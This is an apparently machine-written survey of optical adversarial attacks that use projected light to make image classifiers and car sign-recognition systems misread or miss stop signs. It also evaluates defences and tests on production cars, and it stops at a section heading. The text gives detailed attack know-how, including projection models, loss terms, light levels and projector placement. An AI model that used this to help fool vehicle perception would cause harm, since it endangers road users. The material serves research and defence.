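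A camera shortens its exposure in response to a bright projection, so an attacker can darken the picture, but only as a whole. For the same reason, lighting the entire scene evenly might barely change the picture. The exposure takes a few frames to adjust, so a pattern looks different just after the projector comes on than it does a moment later.

### OPAD and the explicit model

To choose a pattern that will look right after all these steps, an attacker needs a projection model, a function that predicts the colour a camera records when a given colour is projected on a given surface. Any error in the model makes the captured picture differ from the planned one, and researchers have removed these mismatches roughly one at a time.

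A crude pattern needs only a rough prediction of what the camera will see. Hu, Shi and Tian (*Adversarial Color Projection*, 2022) covered the whole object with a single colour. They simulated the projection by blending the colour into a photograph, and used EOT to allow for errors in brightness, colour and position. The attack succeeded in 100% of indoor tests and 82% of outdoor tests. A uniform tint has no details to line up with the object, but it is easy to see. Fainter and finer patterns require a more accurate prediction.

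Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, in *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), built the prediction into the attack. Their method, OPAD, uses this formula for each point on the object:

g = V · M(f) + b

Here f is the colour sent to the projector, as three numbers between 0 and 1, and g is the colour the camera records. M is the projector's response curve, which is not linear, so an attacker who wants half of full light must send about 0.73 rather than 0.5. V is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how much of each projected colour ends up in each recorded colour. It accounts for the surface's reflectance and for the overlap between colours, since a camera's red filters also let through a little of the projector's green light. The offset b is the contribution of the ambient light. V and b vary from point to point.

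Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Take one step of an ordinary digital attack, such as PGD, on the predicted picture.
2. Run the formula backwards to find the projector input that would produce the new picture.
3. Set any input below 0 or above 1 to the nearest allowed value.
4. Run the formula forwards to find out what the corrected input will really look like, and continue from there.

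Without steps 2 to 4, the attack can settle on colours that the projector can't produce.

To test whether the detailed model helped, Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a book for each of 15 random objects. OPAD succeeded 10 times, compared with 3 for an earlier method that corrects colours in the same way across the whole picture.

In one test, a pattern computed for a metal stop sign at ISO 800 (a measure of the camera's sensitivity) still made a classifier label the sign "Speed 60" at ISO 200, 400 and 1600. It failed at ISO 3200, where many pixels were saturated. The pattern also worked after a 30-degree change of viewpoint but failed when the camera zoomed out too far.

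### Objects that no pattern can attack

The formula also implies a limit on the colours any pattern can produce. The possible projector inputs at one point form a cube, which M and V transform into a slanted box of reachable colours. The box is large for rough fabric, but on shiny or nearly saturated surfaces V makes it almost flat, so the attacker can shift the colour in only one or two directions. A bright red shirt, for example, is hard to alter because its red channel is already close to the maximum.

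In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and a total of +2, the attacker had to shift every pixel by 0.004 to bring the total to zero. If the optics allow shifts of only 0.002, the total falls to +1 and the answer remains "stop sign", however much visible change the attacker would accept. Optical limits are also why Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that OPAD can't be made unnoticeable. On a difficult surface, the optics set a minimum strength for the projected pattern, and even their successful patterns remained visible.

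The paper's theory covers only linear classifiers, so its claim to show exactly which objects an attacker can and can't fool goes too far for deep networks. In the main experiment, 31 of 64 targeted attacks on four objects worked: 16 of 16 on a cardigan, 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear. The paper attributes the differences to the objects' surfaces, but the resemblance between the object and the wrong label clearly mattered too. The teddy bear was classified as "wool" in 3 of 4 attempts but never as any of the other three targets in 12 attempts, although its surface was the same throughout. Three of the mug's four successes had "whiskey jug" as the target.

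Cheap equipment makes an explicit model harder to calibrate. In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked face recognition using a portable projector with a lower resolution than its input. Its picture also showed moiré, the wavy interference pattern seen when filming a screen. They worked around the problems they couldn't model accurately by using only the range in which the projector's response is nearly linear, working in shades of grey, keeping small blocks of pixels similar, and adding simulated moiré during optimisation. The similarity score between the attacker's face and the target's fell by an average of only 14% from the digital version to the projected one. This figure somewhat understates the drop, because they counted the best of three photographs for each projected face.

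### SPAA and the learned simulator

OPAD's formula links each camera pixel to a single projector pixel, so it leaves out blur and any light that bounces from one part of an object to another. Huang and Ling, in *SPAA* (2022), replaced the formula with a neural network called PCNet. One part learns where each projector pixel lands in the picture, and the other learns how the colours change. For each new scene, they projected 500 images and photographed the results, which took about three minutes, then trained the network on the pairs for another six and a half minutes.

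The attack needs a simulator because software can't compute gradients through a real scene. Measuring them instead would take 196,608 separate projections for a single step of the attack, one for each colour value in a 256 by 256 pattern. With PCNet simulating the scene in front of the classifier, software can compute all the gradients at once.

Each step strengthens the attack if the simulated picture doesn't yet fool the classifier with 90% confidence, or if the change is still below a chosen size. Otherwise, the step makes the pattern fainter. The attack aims for 90% confidence because a pattern that only just works in the simulator will often fail in a real room.

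Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a two-stage approach that first attacks the photograph digitally, then looks for a projection that reproduces the result. The digital stage doesn't model the optics, so it may put part of the pattern in an object's shadow, where the projector's light can't reach. PCNet, by contrast, receives a mask of the areas that the projector lights directly. Across 13 scenes with ten target labels each, SPAA produced the chosen label in 68% of trials on Inception v3, 92% on ResNet-18 and 83% on VGG-16 (three standard classifiers of everyday photographs). The two-stage approach produced it in 20%, 41% and 34% of trials, with changes of similar size. When any wrong label counted, SPAA succeeded in all 13 scenes on all three classifiers.

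These are high success rates for faint patterns, but they apply to one camera position and one lighting condition per trained simulator. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation. The attacker also needs a separate pattern for every classifier.

### CAPAA and several classifiers

*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept PCNet but optimised one pattern against three classifiers at once by adding up their losses. It also used attention maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a classifier's answer, to concentrate the light on the object. Light on the background may leave the frame or disappear behind the object when the camera moves.

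One experiment compared two projector attacks, CAPAA and SPAA, on ten objects under seven camera settings: the original one, four other angles up to 30 degrees away, and two other focal lengths. On average, CAPAA made classifiers give a wrong label in 82.0% of cases, compared with 64.7% for SPAA, even though SPAA could use a separate pattern for each classifier.

This improvement came from attacking the classifiers jointly. A pattern that has to fool three classifiers probably relies less on the quirks of any one of them, which may also help it still work when the angle changes. The attention maps made the patterns fainter but didn't cause the improvement, because a version without them also reached 82.0%.

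Li and colleagues call CAPAA "classifier-agnostic", but its advantage over SPAA mostly disappeared on classifiers not used in the optimisation. On four of these, CAPAA succeeded in 29% to 58% of cases and SPAA in 27% to 55%. CAPAA still computes its pattern from a single viewpoint.

### VIPA and unseen viewpoints

*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) handles changes in viewpoint with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged, partly transparent discs in space that software can quickly render from any position. VIPA also gives each disc a base colour and a roughness. The renderer follows much the same steps as the additive formula at the start. It applies the projector's curve and blur, multiplies by a reflectance that now depends on the angle, adds ambient light, applies the camera's tone curve and clips the result.

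To build this model, the researchers photographed each scene from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns, including black, white and grey. They then optimised a single pattern over 30 steps. Each step rendered all 18 views and averaged their losses, which were computed using three classifiers. This is EOT with a measured scene in place of artificial distortions. On a laptop, building the model took about 15 minutes per scene, and computing the pattern took another 30 to 45.

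The patterns were tested on five real scenes, each from 20 new viewpoints, with three classifiers and three limits on pattern strength. This gave 900 trials per method for each type of attack.

| Method | Patterns used for the three classifiers | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | Three | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | One | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | One | 74.9% | 32.0% |

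VIPA's average colour change was no larger than those of the other two, so stronger light doesn't explain its lead. A separate test on three new scenes suggests that the lead came from using more viewpoints. The pattern produced a wrong label in 51% of trials with one view in the optimisation, 69% with five views, and 91% with all 18. Success in producing a chosen label rose from 10% to 51%.

The column for a chosen label is the better evidence. In the other column, an attack counts as successful whenever the classifier departs from its usual label for the object, even if an odd viewing angle would have caused the error without an attack. VIPA's full name describes it as "view-invariant", which overstates the result, since the method fails in a quarter of the easier trials. The viewpoints also varied much more in angle than in distance. In the one scene for which Han and colleagues list them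 in the main text, the camera moved up to 57 degrees to the side but stayed between 63 and 75 centimetres from the object. The view from a car approaching a sign generally changes more in distance than in angle. Huang is also an author of SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA, so all these comparisons come from a single line of work.

VIPA has trouble with dark surfaces, which absorb most of the projected light, and with intricate shapes such as potted plants. The object must also stay exactly where it was during the measurements, because even a slight movement misaligns the pattern.

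### PAPLA and optimising in the scene itself

Every simulator introduces some errors, which Biton and colleagues avoided by not using one. Their method, PAPLA, projects a pattern onto the real object, photographs the result, uses an existing attack algorithm to update the pattern, and repeats. The photographs already include the effects of the projector's curve, the surface and the camera's processing, so the attacker doesn't have to model them.

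In the lab, Biton and colleagues compared projected patches with digitally computed patches printed on a professional printer. In one attack on the detector YOLOv3, the printed patches left its confidence at 1.00 for a stop sign and 0.96 for a model car, while the projected patches lowered it to 0 and 0.16. Outdoors, the confidence score for a parked car fell from 0.95 to 0, and the score for a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39, which hides the sign only if the system's detection threshold is above 0.39.

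This test of physical optimisation is weaker than it seems. The projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the printed ones, so some of their advantage may be due to brightness alone. The test also lacked a comparison with a projection computed in a simulator such as PCNet, which would have isolated the benefit of optimising in the real scene.

Biton and colleagues also describe PAPLA as robust to ambient light, which seems to contradict the third limit. In 81 runs with different projectors, light levels, distances and angles, the median drop in confidence was 12.7% at 100 lux, 10.6% at 200 and 8.9% at 400. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they are in the direction the additive model predicts. The range of light levels was also narrow for such strong projectors. If the brightest projector, at 6,000 lumens, lit one square metre, its brightest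 point would still be 16 times as bright as an unlit point at 400 lux, so the test can't support any conclusion about daylight.

Optimising the pattern in the real scene also has practical drawbacks. Pixel values drift even when nothing in the scene changes, so the detector's confidence fluctuated during the outdoor runs instead of falling steadily. The object has to stay still, and the attacker has to keep a projector and a camera pointed at it throughout the optimisation, while anyone who passes can see the trial patterns.

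## The SLAP attack and its results

Like PAPLA, SLAP starts with a projector pointed at the real object, but needs the object for only a few minutes. Lovisotto and colleagues projected 27 plain colours onto a stop sign, trained a small neural network to predict how a camera would record other colours, and then computed the attack pattern entirely in software. They tested the patterns on four image-recognition networks, at five indoor light levels and from a moving car.

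### The case for light

The attacker wants a car's cameras to miss a stop sign so that the car drives on. The attacker controls a projector near the sign and has a clear line of sight to it. The main experiments are white-box, and others rely on transfer.

Stickers could serve the same purpose, but a sticker hides the sign from every passing car. Lovisotto and colleagues compare this to removing or covering the sign, and expect people to become suspicious when one car after another fails to stop. A projector can target a single car and then be switched off. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sign and leaves nothing on it. A projector can also tint the whole sign, whereas a sticker concentrates its effect in a small patch, which some defences are designed to detect.

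Timing is the strongest of these arguments, since an attacker who doesn't care which cars miss the sign could cover it with a bag. It also has the least evidence, because the researchers filmed the sign with the pattern already on and report no trial in which they switched it on for one car and off for the next.

### Predicting colours from 27 samples

A projector can produce about 16.7 million colours. Lovisotto and colleagues used only 27, combining three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the sign under each one with a webcam. They took the median of ten frames per colour to reduce sensor noise, and left the sign unlit for ten frames between colours because the camera needs a few frames to adjust.

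They then grouped the sign's pixels by their original colour and averaged each group, which gave sets of three colours: the surface colour, the projected colour and the colour the camera recorded. They trained a network with two hidden layers to predict the recorded colour from the other two. Its error, summed over the three colour channels, was between 0.011 and 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than 1% per channel.

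OPAD fits a separate formula for each point on the object, while SLAP's projection model takes only colours as input, not positions. All the red points on the sign therefore contribute to the same prediction, which helps explain why 27 colours are enough. The model can't represent a beam that is brighter in the middle than at the edges, or a surface that curves away from the projector, but neither limitation matters much on a flat sign.

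The researchers built the model with the webcam but filmed the attacks with a phone. In dim light the patterns worked almost perfectly on the phone's video, so SLAP, unlike L-HAWK, doesn't seem to need measurements from the same type of camera as the victim's.

### The loss, term by term

The pattern is a grid of 25 by 25 cells, each with a single colour, so the attacker has 1,875 numbers to choose. The optimisation solves this problem:

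minimise E[ J(f(t + m · q(x, w))) ] + λ‖q(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w) over w

Here w is the pattern and x is a picture of the unlit sign. The projection model q predicts how the sign will look with the pattern on it. The transformation m then resizes and tilts the lit sign, t supplies a road scene as the background, and f is the network under attack.

J measures how strongly f still detects the stop sign. For a classifier, J is the probability of "stop sign", so any other label suits the attacker. For a detector, J is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities of all the boxes. Suppose three boxes cover the sign, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Lowering only the strongest to 0.1 reduces the sum from 1.8 to 1.0, but f still detects the sign in the second box. Because J includes every box, the optimisation works to lower the other probabilities too.

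E is the average over random backgrounds and transformations, as in EOT. The λ term penalises the difference between the lit and unlit signs as the camera would record them. This counts all the light the attacker adds, unlike a comparison with a grey-lit object. TV is the total variation penalty, as in the eyeglass attack. The paper reports no test of whether people noticed the finished patterns.

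Each colour value in w must lie between 0 and 1, the projector's range. The researchers optimised an unrestricted number v and set w = (tanh v + 1) / 2, which keeps w within the range for any v, instead of clipping values that fell outside it. For example, w is 0.5 when v is 0 and 0.98 when v is 2. They found that the optimisation converged faster this way.

The coarse grid helps the attack work at a distance. The signs used in the optimisation range from 25 to 90 pixels wide in the image. If the grid spans the sign, each cell is one pixel wide at the smallest size and about 3.6 pixels wide at the largest, so the pattern contains no detail that would disappear at the far end of the range.

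| What varied | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Several road scenes, with the sign on a post | The post helps detectors recognise the sign |
| Size of the sign | 25 to 90 pixels | The car approaches from a distance |
| Viewing angle | Up to 30° horizontally and vertically | Signs usually stand beside the lane and above the camera |
| Rotation | Up to 5° | Small rotations alone can cause errors |
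| Brightness | Up to 13 steps out of 255 | Light and camera settings change |
| Aspect ratio | 4:3 to 16:9 | Detectors squash the frame into a square |

The researchers generated 600 new pictures for each of 50 rounds and used the hardest fifth of the batches twice. For Yolov3, the computation took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The brightness range is narrow compared with the difference between a dim and a bright room, and the researchers computed separate patterns for each indoor light level.

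### Results indoors

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked two object detectors and two sign classifiers. Yolov3 finds and labels objects in a single pass through the network. Mask-RCNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them, which makes it up to 14 times slower. The classifiers, Lisa-CNN for American signs and Gtsrb-CNN for mostly German ones, come from the sticker experiments of Eykholt and colleagues. Both need a picture cropped to the sign, so Lovisotto's team marked the sign by hand and used tracking software to follow it through the video.

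The researchers filmed a real stop sign in a lecture theatre, from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. The projector stood 2 metres from the sign. They tested each network with the pattern computed for it. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of frames in which the network did not detect a stop sign.

| Ambient light | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
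|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

At 120 lux, the attack worked at nearly every distance and angle. Mask-RCNN was somewhat more resistant at close range. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from the octagonal outline alone, which a projector can't change, or even from a faint reflection in a window.

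The attack weakened in brighter light because the projector could no longer produce the colours it needed. Even in software, before the pattern was projected, the optimisation's final loss for Gtsrb-CNN rose from 0.01 at 120 lux to 9.12 at 600 lux (summed over a batch of 20 pictures). Meanwhile, the projection model's error fell from 0.020 to 0.011, probably because a weak projection changes the colours less and is easier to predict. A more accurate projection model would therefore have helped little in bright light.

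The classifier success rates in the table need some caution. They come from the researchers' comparison of defences, and the transfer experiment gives lower rates for what seem to be the same white-box attacks, such as 7.2% instead of 12.79% for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux, and 57.5% instead of 69.05% for Lisa-CNN. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

More seriously, some of the errors had little to do with the optimisation. At 440 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with its own pattern, but also in 40.3% with the pattern made for Yolov3 and 41.1% with the one for Mask-RCNN. At 600 lux, the pattern made for Yolov3 fooled it in 32.5% of frames and its own in only 7.2%. Perhaps any coloured light confused this classifier, or some of the videos were harder than others. The researchers show an indoor baseline with no projection on the sign only for 180 lux, which isn't enough to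 tell which explanation is right.

At 440 lux, the pattern computed for Yolov3 hid the sign from it in 49.5% of frames, while the other three patterns did so in 0.7% to 5.4%, so the computed pattern clearly mattered for this detector.

The researchers also tried the attack on a "give way" sign with the two classifiers and on a bottle with the two detectors, but they give example pictures for these tests rather than success rates. They found that signs are easier targets than most objects because signs reflect so much light.

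### The road test

For the outdoor test, Lovisotto and colleagues mounted the sign 2 metres high beside a private road at their university and again placed the projector about 2 metres in front of it. They drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset on a clear October day, with the headlights on and a phone filming from inside the car. The ambient light on the sign was about 120 lux. They reused the patterns from the lecture theatre at the same light level.

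Both classifiers missed the sign in 100% of frames, and both detectors missed it in more than 77%. The measurements ran from 18 metres away to about 7 metres, where the sign left the camera's view. The tests included a moving camera and a real road, and the patterns still worked there without being optimised for that location. This is stronger evidence than most projector studies offer, since many use a fixed camera and a pattern computed for a single scene.

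The number of frames overstates the size of the test. At 240 frames per second, driving those 11 metres yields about 630 to 950 frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, and all of them show the same sign on the same road on one evening. The rates above are for the darkest condition, though the researchers also filmed approaches at 190, 280 and 450 lux.

The projector's position is another limitation, because equipment 2 metres in front of a stop sign would be easy to notice. The researchers calculated that more powerful projectors could deliver the same light from 7.5 to 13 metres away, but they didn't test this. They also expected high-beam headlights to weaken the attack. The recordings show only the networks' output for each frame, not whether a real car would drive past the sign.

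### Transfer to other networks and to Google Vision

To test whether the attack works without knowledge of the target, the researchers ran the videos of each pattern through all the other networks. They also sent frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose parameters they didn't have. The table shows the share of frames without a detected stop sign at 120 lux.

| Pattern computed for | Yolov3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN | Google Vision |
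|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolov3 | 100.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 100.0% |
| Mask-RCNN | 98.7% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 100.0% |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 40.5% | 37.0% | 99.9% | 51.4% | 72.4% |
| Lisa-CNN | 29.4% | 28.1% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 77.1% |

Patterns transferred well between the two detectors in dim light, but poorly from detectors to classifiers. Transfer also declined faster than white-box success as the light increased. At 180 lux, Yolov3's pattern hid the sign from Yolov3 in 99.9% of frames, but from Mask-RCNN in only 4.0%. Mask-RCNN's pattern hid it from Yolov3 in 96.3%. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that patterns computed on more complex models transfer better. Four networks are too few to establish this, but an attacker would have good reason to try the more complex model first.

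The results for Google Vision rest on far fewer frames. The researchers sent the service only one frame in 30, which left fewer than 170 for each pattern at 120 lux. They then excluded frames from beyond 6 metres, because the service usually missed the unaltered sign at that distance. Any stop-sign label with a confidence above 0.01 counted as a detection, which made the attack harder. The paper gives no miss rate for the unaltered sign within 6 metres, so the reported success rates can't be attributed entirely to the attack. At 600 lux, the sign went undetected in 16% to 24% of frames across the four patterns, and some of these may be ordinary misses.

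The test shows that SLAP can fool a commercial image service at close range in a dim room, but it provides no evidence about the networks inside commercial cars.

### How SentiNet looks for a patch

Most defences against adversarial examples assume a small change to every pixel. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed *SentiNet* for physical attacks instead. They reasoned that a sticker or patch must be strong enough to work in many different pictures, and that a defender can use this strength to detect it.

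SentiNet checks a picture in four steps:

1. Find the region that contributed most to the network's answer, using the gradients inside the network. Remove the parts that also support other likely labels.
2. Paste this region onto about 100 clean pictures and count how many of them now receive the suspicious label.
3. Fill the region with something meaningless, such as random noise, paste it onto the same pictures again and record the network's average confidence.
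4. Compare both numbers with those of ordinary pictures, and raise an alarm if the combination is unusual.

The third step is needed because a large region can change the network's answer just by covering up the object. Suppose a small patch makes the network label 90 of 100 clean pictures "speed limit", while noise of the same shape leaves its confidence at 0.9. The patch's content must then have caused the change, and SentiNet raises an alarm. A region that covers most of the picture may also change the label on 90 pictures, but noise of that shape would reduce the confidence to perhaps 0.2. A harmless object that fills the frame produces the same results.

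In tests on patches and on networks with hidden triggers, SentiNet caught 96% of attacks on average and accepted 95% of clean pictures. Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana beside a printed patch. SentiNet flagged the patch in 93.7% of 541 frames and accepted 90.2% of 610 frames without it.

### Why a lit sign passes

SLAP changes the whole sign, and the classifiers receive a picture cropped to the sign. The influential region therefore tends to be large, and resembles an ordinary object that fills the frame when SentiNet analyzes it. Lovisotto and colleagues tested about 100 attacked frames per network and light level, and SentiNet missed 93% to 100% of them. They had replaced SentiNet's method of finding influential regions with a finer one, because the original produced a map of only 4 by 4 blocks on these networks.

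Chou and colleagues restricted their claim for SentiNet to attacks on a small, connected part of the image, and had already noted that changes to the whole image could mislead the method, so this result is consistent with their claim. The test shows that an attacker with a projector can make changes that fall outside that restriction, which is usually not possible with a sticker.

The researchers tested SentiNet only with the two classifiers. In a full road scene, the lit sign would again be a small region, but this would not help a defender if the detector missed the sign, because SentiNet needs a label to find the region behind it.

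*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) found that SentiNet also rarely detected changing optical perturbations. The attacked images largely overlapped the normal ones on both of SentiNet's measures.

### Random resizing and adversarial training

Input randomisation resizes each picture by a random amount and pads its edges before the network processes it. This is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact pixel positions. SLAP does not depend on these, because its optimisation already averages over many sizes and angles. The other defence the researchers tried, adversarial training, adds attacked pictures to the training data. They retrained both classifiers from scratch with examples made by the fast gradient sign method, which produces digital perturbations rather than projected patterns.

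| Network and ambient light | No defence | Random resizing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gtsrb-CNN, 120 lux | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 300 lux | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% |
| Gtsrb-CNN, 600 lux | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% |
| Lisa-CNN, 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Lisa-CNN, 300 lux | 99.81% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| Lisa-CNN, 600 lux | 69.05% | 95.71% | 0.04% |

Random resizing often increased the attack's success rate. The defence can't have made the projection stronger, so it must have made the classifiers worse. Lovisotto and colleagues concluded that the original training had included too little variation in size and position, which is another sign that the two classifiers were already fragile.

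Adversarial training looks much better, and lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures by less than 0.4 percentage points. At 120 lux, it reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20.23% for Gtsrb-CNN and 0.06% for Lisa-CNN. At 300 lux, however, Gtsrb-CNN improved by only 8 points.

These figures overstate what the defence achieved, because the researchers tested the retrained networks on the old patterns, which were computed for the original parameters. The last column of the table therefore measures how well those patterns transfer from the original networks to the retrained ones. An attacker with white-box access would compute a new pattern for the retrained network, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

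As a control, Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained the classifiers from scratch without adversarial examples. The old patterns then fooled Lisa-CNN in 0.0% of frames at every light level, so ordinary retraining did as well as adversarial training. For Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux, the paper's tables conflict. One gives a success rate of 16.1% against the adversarially trained version, while another gives 0.0% for that version and 16.1% for the ordinarily retrained one. Whichever is right, ordinary retraining reduced the success rate from 99.9% to 16.1% or less.

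The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adversarial training protects against SLAP, though such training may still help. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* used physically realisable perturbations in training and found that this partly mitigated its own attack, especially in brighter light. The same seems plausible for projectors, since bright light reduces the range of colours an attacker can produce and the number of patterns a defender has to learn.

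### A similar attack on a model car

*Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication of SLAP. The researchers used the same kind of colour model, the same coarse grid and nearly the same loss, but tried to hide a car instead of a sign. Because a car is curved, they added a model of how its surface bends the projected pattern. They built this model by projecting a checkerboard onto the car and marking by hand where the corners of the squares landed.

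The researchers tested the attack indoors on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, filming with a phone that moved along a rail. At 1.5 metres, Yolov3 missed the car in 59% of frames at 100 lux, 31% at 200 lux and 23% at 500 lux. It never missed the car without the attack. The miss rate under attack reached 100% at 100 lux when the phone was nearly straight behind the car, 1.5 to 2 metres away.

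Mask-RCNN missed the car in 46%, 36% and 18% of frames under attack at 100, 200 and 500 lux, but it also missed the car in 26%, 30% and 25% of frames without an attack. The projection therefore raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, the miss rate was 7 points lower with the pattern on the car.

These results support SLAP's findings that ambient light quickly weakens the attack and that Mask-RCNN resists it better. The attack didn't reach SLAP's near-perfect success rates at the average viewing angle on a curved object. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the drop to angles from which less of the pattern was visible to the camera. The two experiments also used different paint and different targets, so the lower rates don't refute SLAP's results for the stop sign.

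Newer projector studies have mostly moved to household objects and image classifiers. *VIPA* compares six projector attacks by visibility, transfer and tolerance of new viewpoints, but it does not include SLAP, so it does not show how the newer methods would perform on a road sign.

### Defences designed for light on signs

A defender can also try to repair the picture before it reaches the recognition network, instead of retraining the network. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeSign, a system that reconstructs a clean picture of a sign from several pictures of it. For training, a second network generated many kinds of contaminated signs, with masks that restricted the damage to different areas. SafeSign can thus learn to repair light patterns without information about how a particular attacker designs them.

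The researchers tested SafeSign against four attacks: infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and SLAP-style projected patterns, with 3,000 contaminated pictures of each. After repair, three recognition networks reached an average accuracy of 94.7%, which was 54.8 percentage points higher than without repair. Repairing pictures of clean signs changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points. SafeSign beat adversarial training by an average of 13.8 points across the four attacks combined. Accuracy levelled off at around 95% once SafeSign received six or more pictures per sign.

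This is the most direct evidence for a defence against SLAP-style patterns, but it comes from generated pictures, not a projector shining on a sign. Cao and colleagues selected the pictures in each set at random from the same type of sign. During a real approach, every frame would show the same sign with the same pattern, so the extra views might add less information. They also did not test an attacker who knows about SafeSign. Such an attacker could include the repair network in the optimisation, as SLAP includes the projection model.

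Defences against other kinds of attack also have to deal with attackers who adapt. Chou and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that many defences fail once an attacker knows how they work, so they tested seven attacks against SentiNet's components. None of the published tests against SLAP-style patterns described here is as thorough.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a defence trained only on clean pictures of signs. It tests the defence against simulated sunlight and headlights, shadows and printable patches, and compares it with nine other defences. It doesn't test computed projector patterns, which can vary in colour from cell to cell, giving the attacker many more choices than a shadow does.

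In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign classifiers with a display that uses near-infrared light, which cameras can record but people can't see. The display changes its lights rapidly so that they merge into one picture, an effect called persistence of vision. Like SLAP, it lets the attacker change the pattern or trigger it remotely. The researchers tested 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. They proposed software to detect the attack and a filter to block near-infrared light before it reaches the sensor. The filter can't stop SLAP, because SLAP uses the same visible light that the camera needs to record the sign. The researchers also built a prototype of their display in visible colours, which the filter wouldn't block either.

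A car could also compare images across cameras and over time. *AD²* (2026) trains a detector on pictures from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, and looks for inconsistencies between them. Comparing cameras may not help much against a projector, since the pattern is physically on the sign and every camera records it. Comparison over time is more promising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that if an object suddenly vanishes from a car's detections, as it would if an attacker switched on the projector during the approach, the car could treat this as suspicious. The attacker could avoid the sudden change by switching the projector on before the sign comes into the car's view, but on a busy road other cars would then be more likely to encounter the pattern too.

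## Fooling a frame and fooling a vehicle

Most of the success rates so far are the share of frames or photographs in which a model erred. A car approaching a sign runs its model many times, combines the results, and then shows a speed limit on the dashboard, brakes, or does nothing. An attack succeeds at frame level when the model errs on one picture, and at system level when the car misses the sign altogether or reacts to a sign that isn't there. An attack with a high frame-level success rate can still fail completely at system level.

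### Stickers on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured system-level success on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published attacks that hide signs with printed stickers: the detector version of RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack) and the later SIB and FTE. They didn't know what networks the cars contained, so they computed each attack on two freely available detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

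This gave six patterns for each kind of sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs (one car did both), which made 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it.

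In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The two successful patterns fooled the same car's stop-sign function in all three drives. Success on research models was evidently a poor guide to success on cars. One of the successful patterns was an RP2 pattern, although RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers (18.9%). FTE had the highest (89.8%) and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original tests, but it failed on all four cars here.

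The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% exists partly because one figure is a share of drives and the other comes mostly from frames. Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, though their versions did about as well as the originals or better on research models. Three drives is a small sample, since a pattern that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight.

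### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign again. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after it disappears.

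To hide a sign, an attacker has to keep the attack working at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, whereas making the car detect a false sign takes only one success.

But memorization can't be the whole explanation for the attacks' failure. The one car without memorization resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that the stickers fooled does memorize signs. Poor transfer to unfamiliar networks probably also accounts for much of the failure.

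### Twenty chances to see the sign

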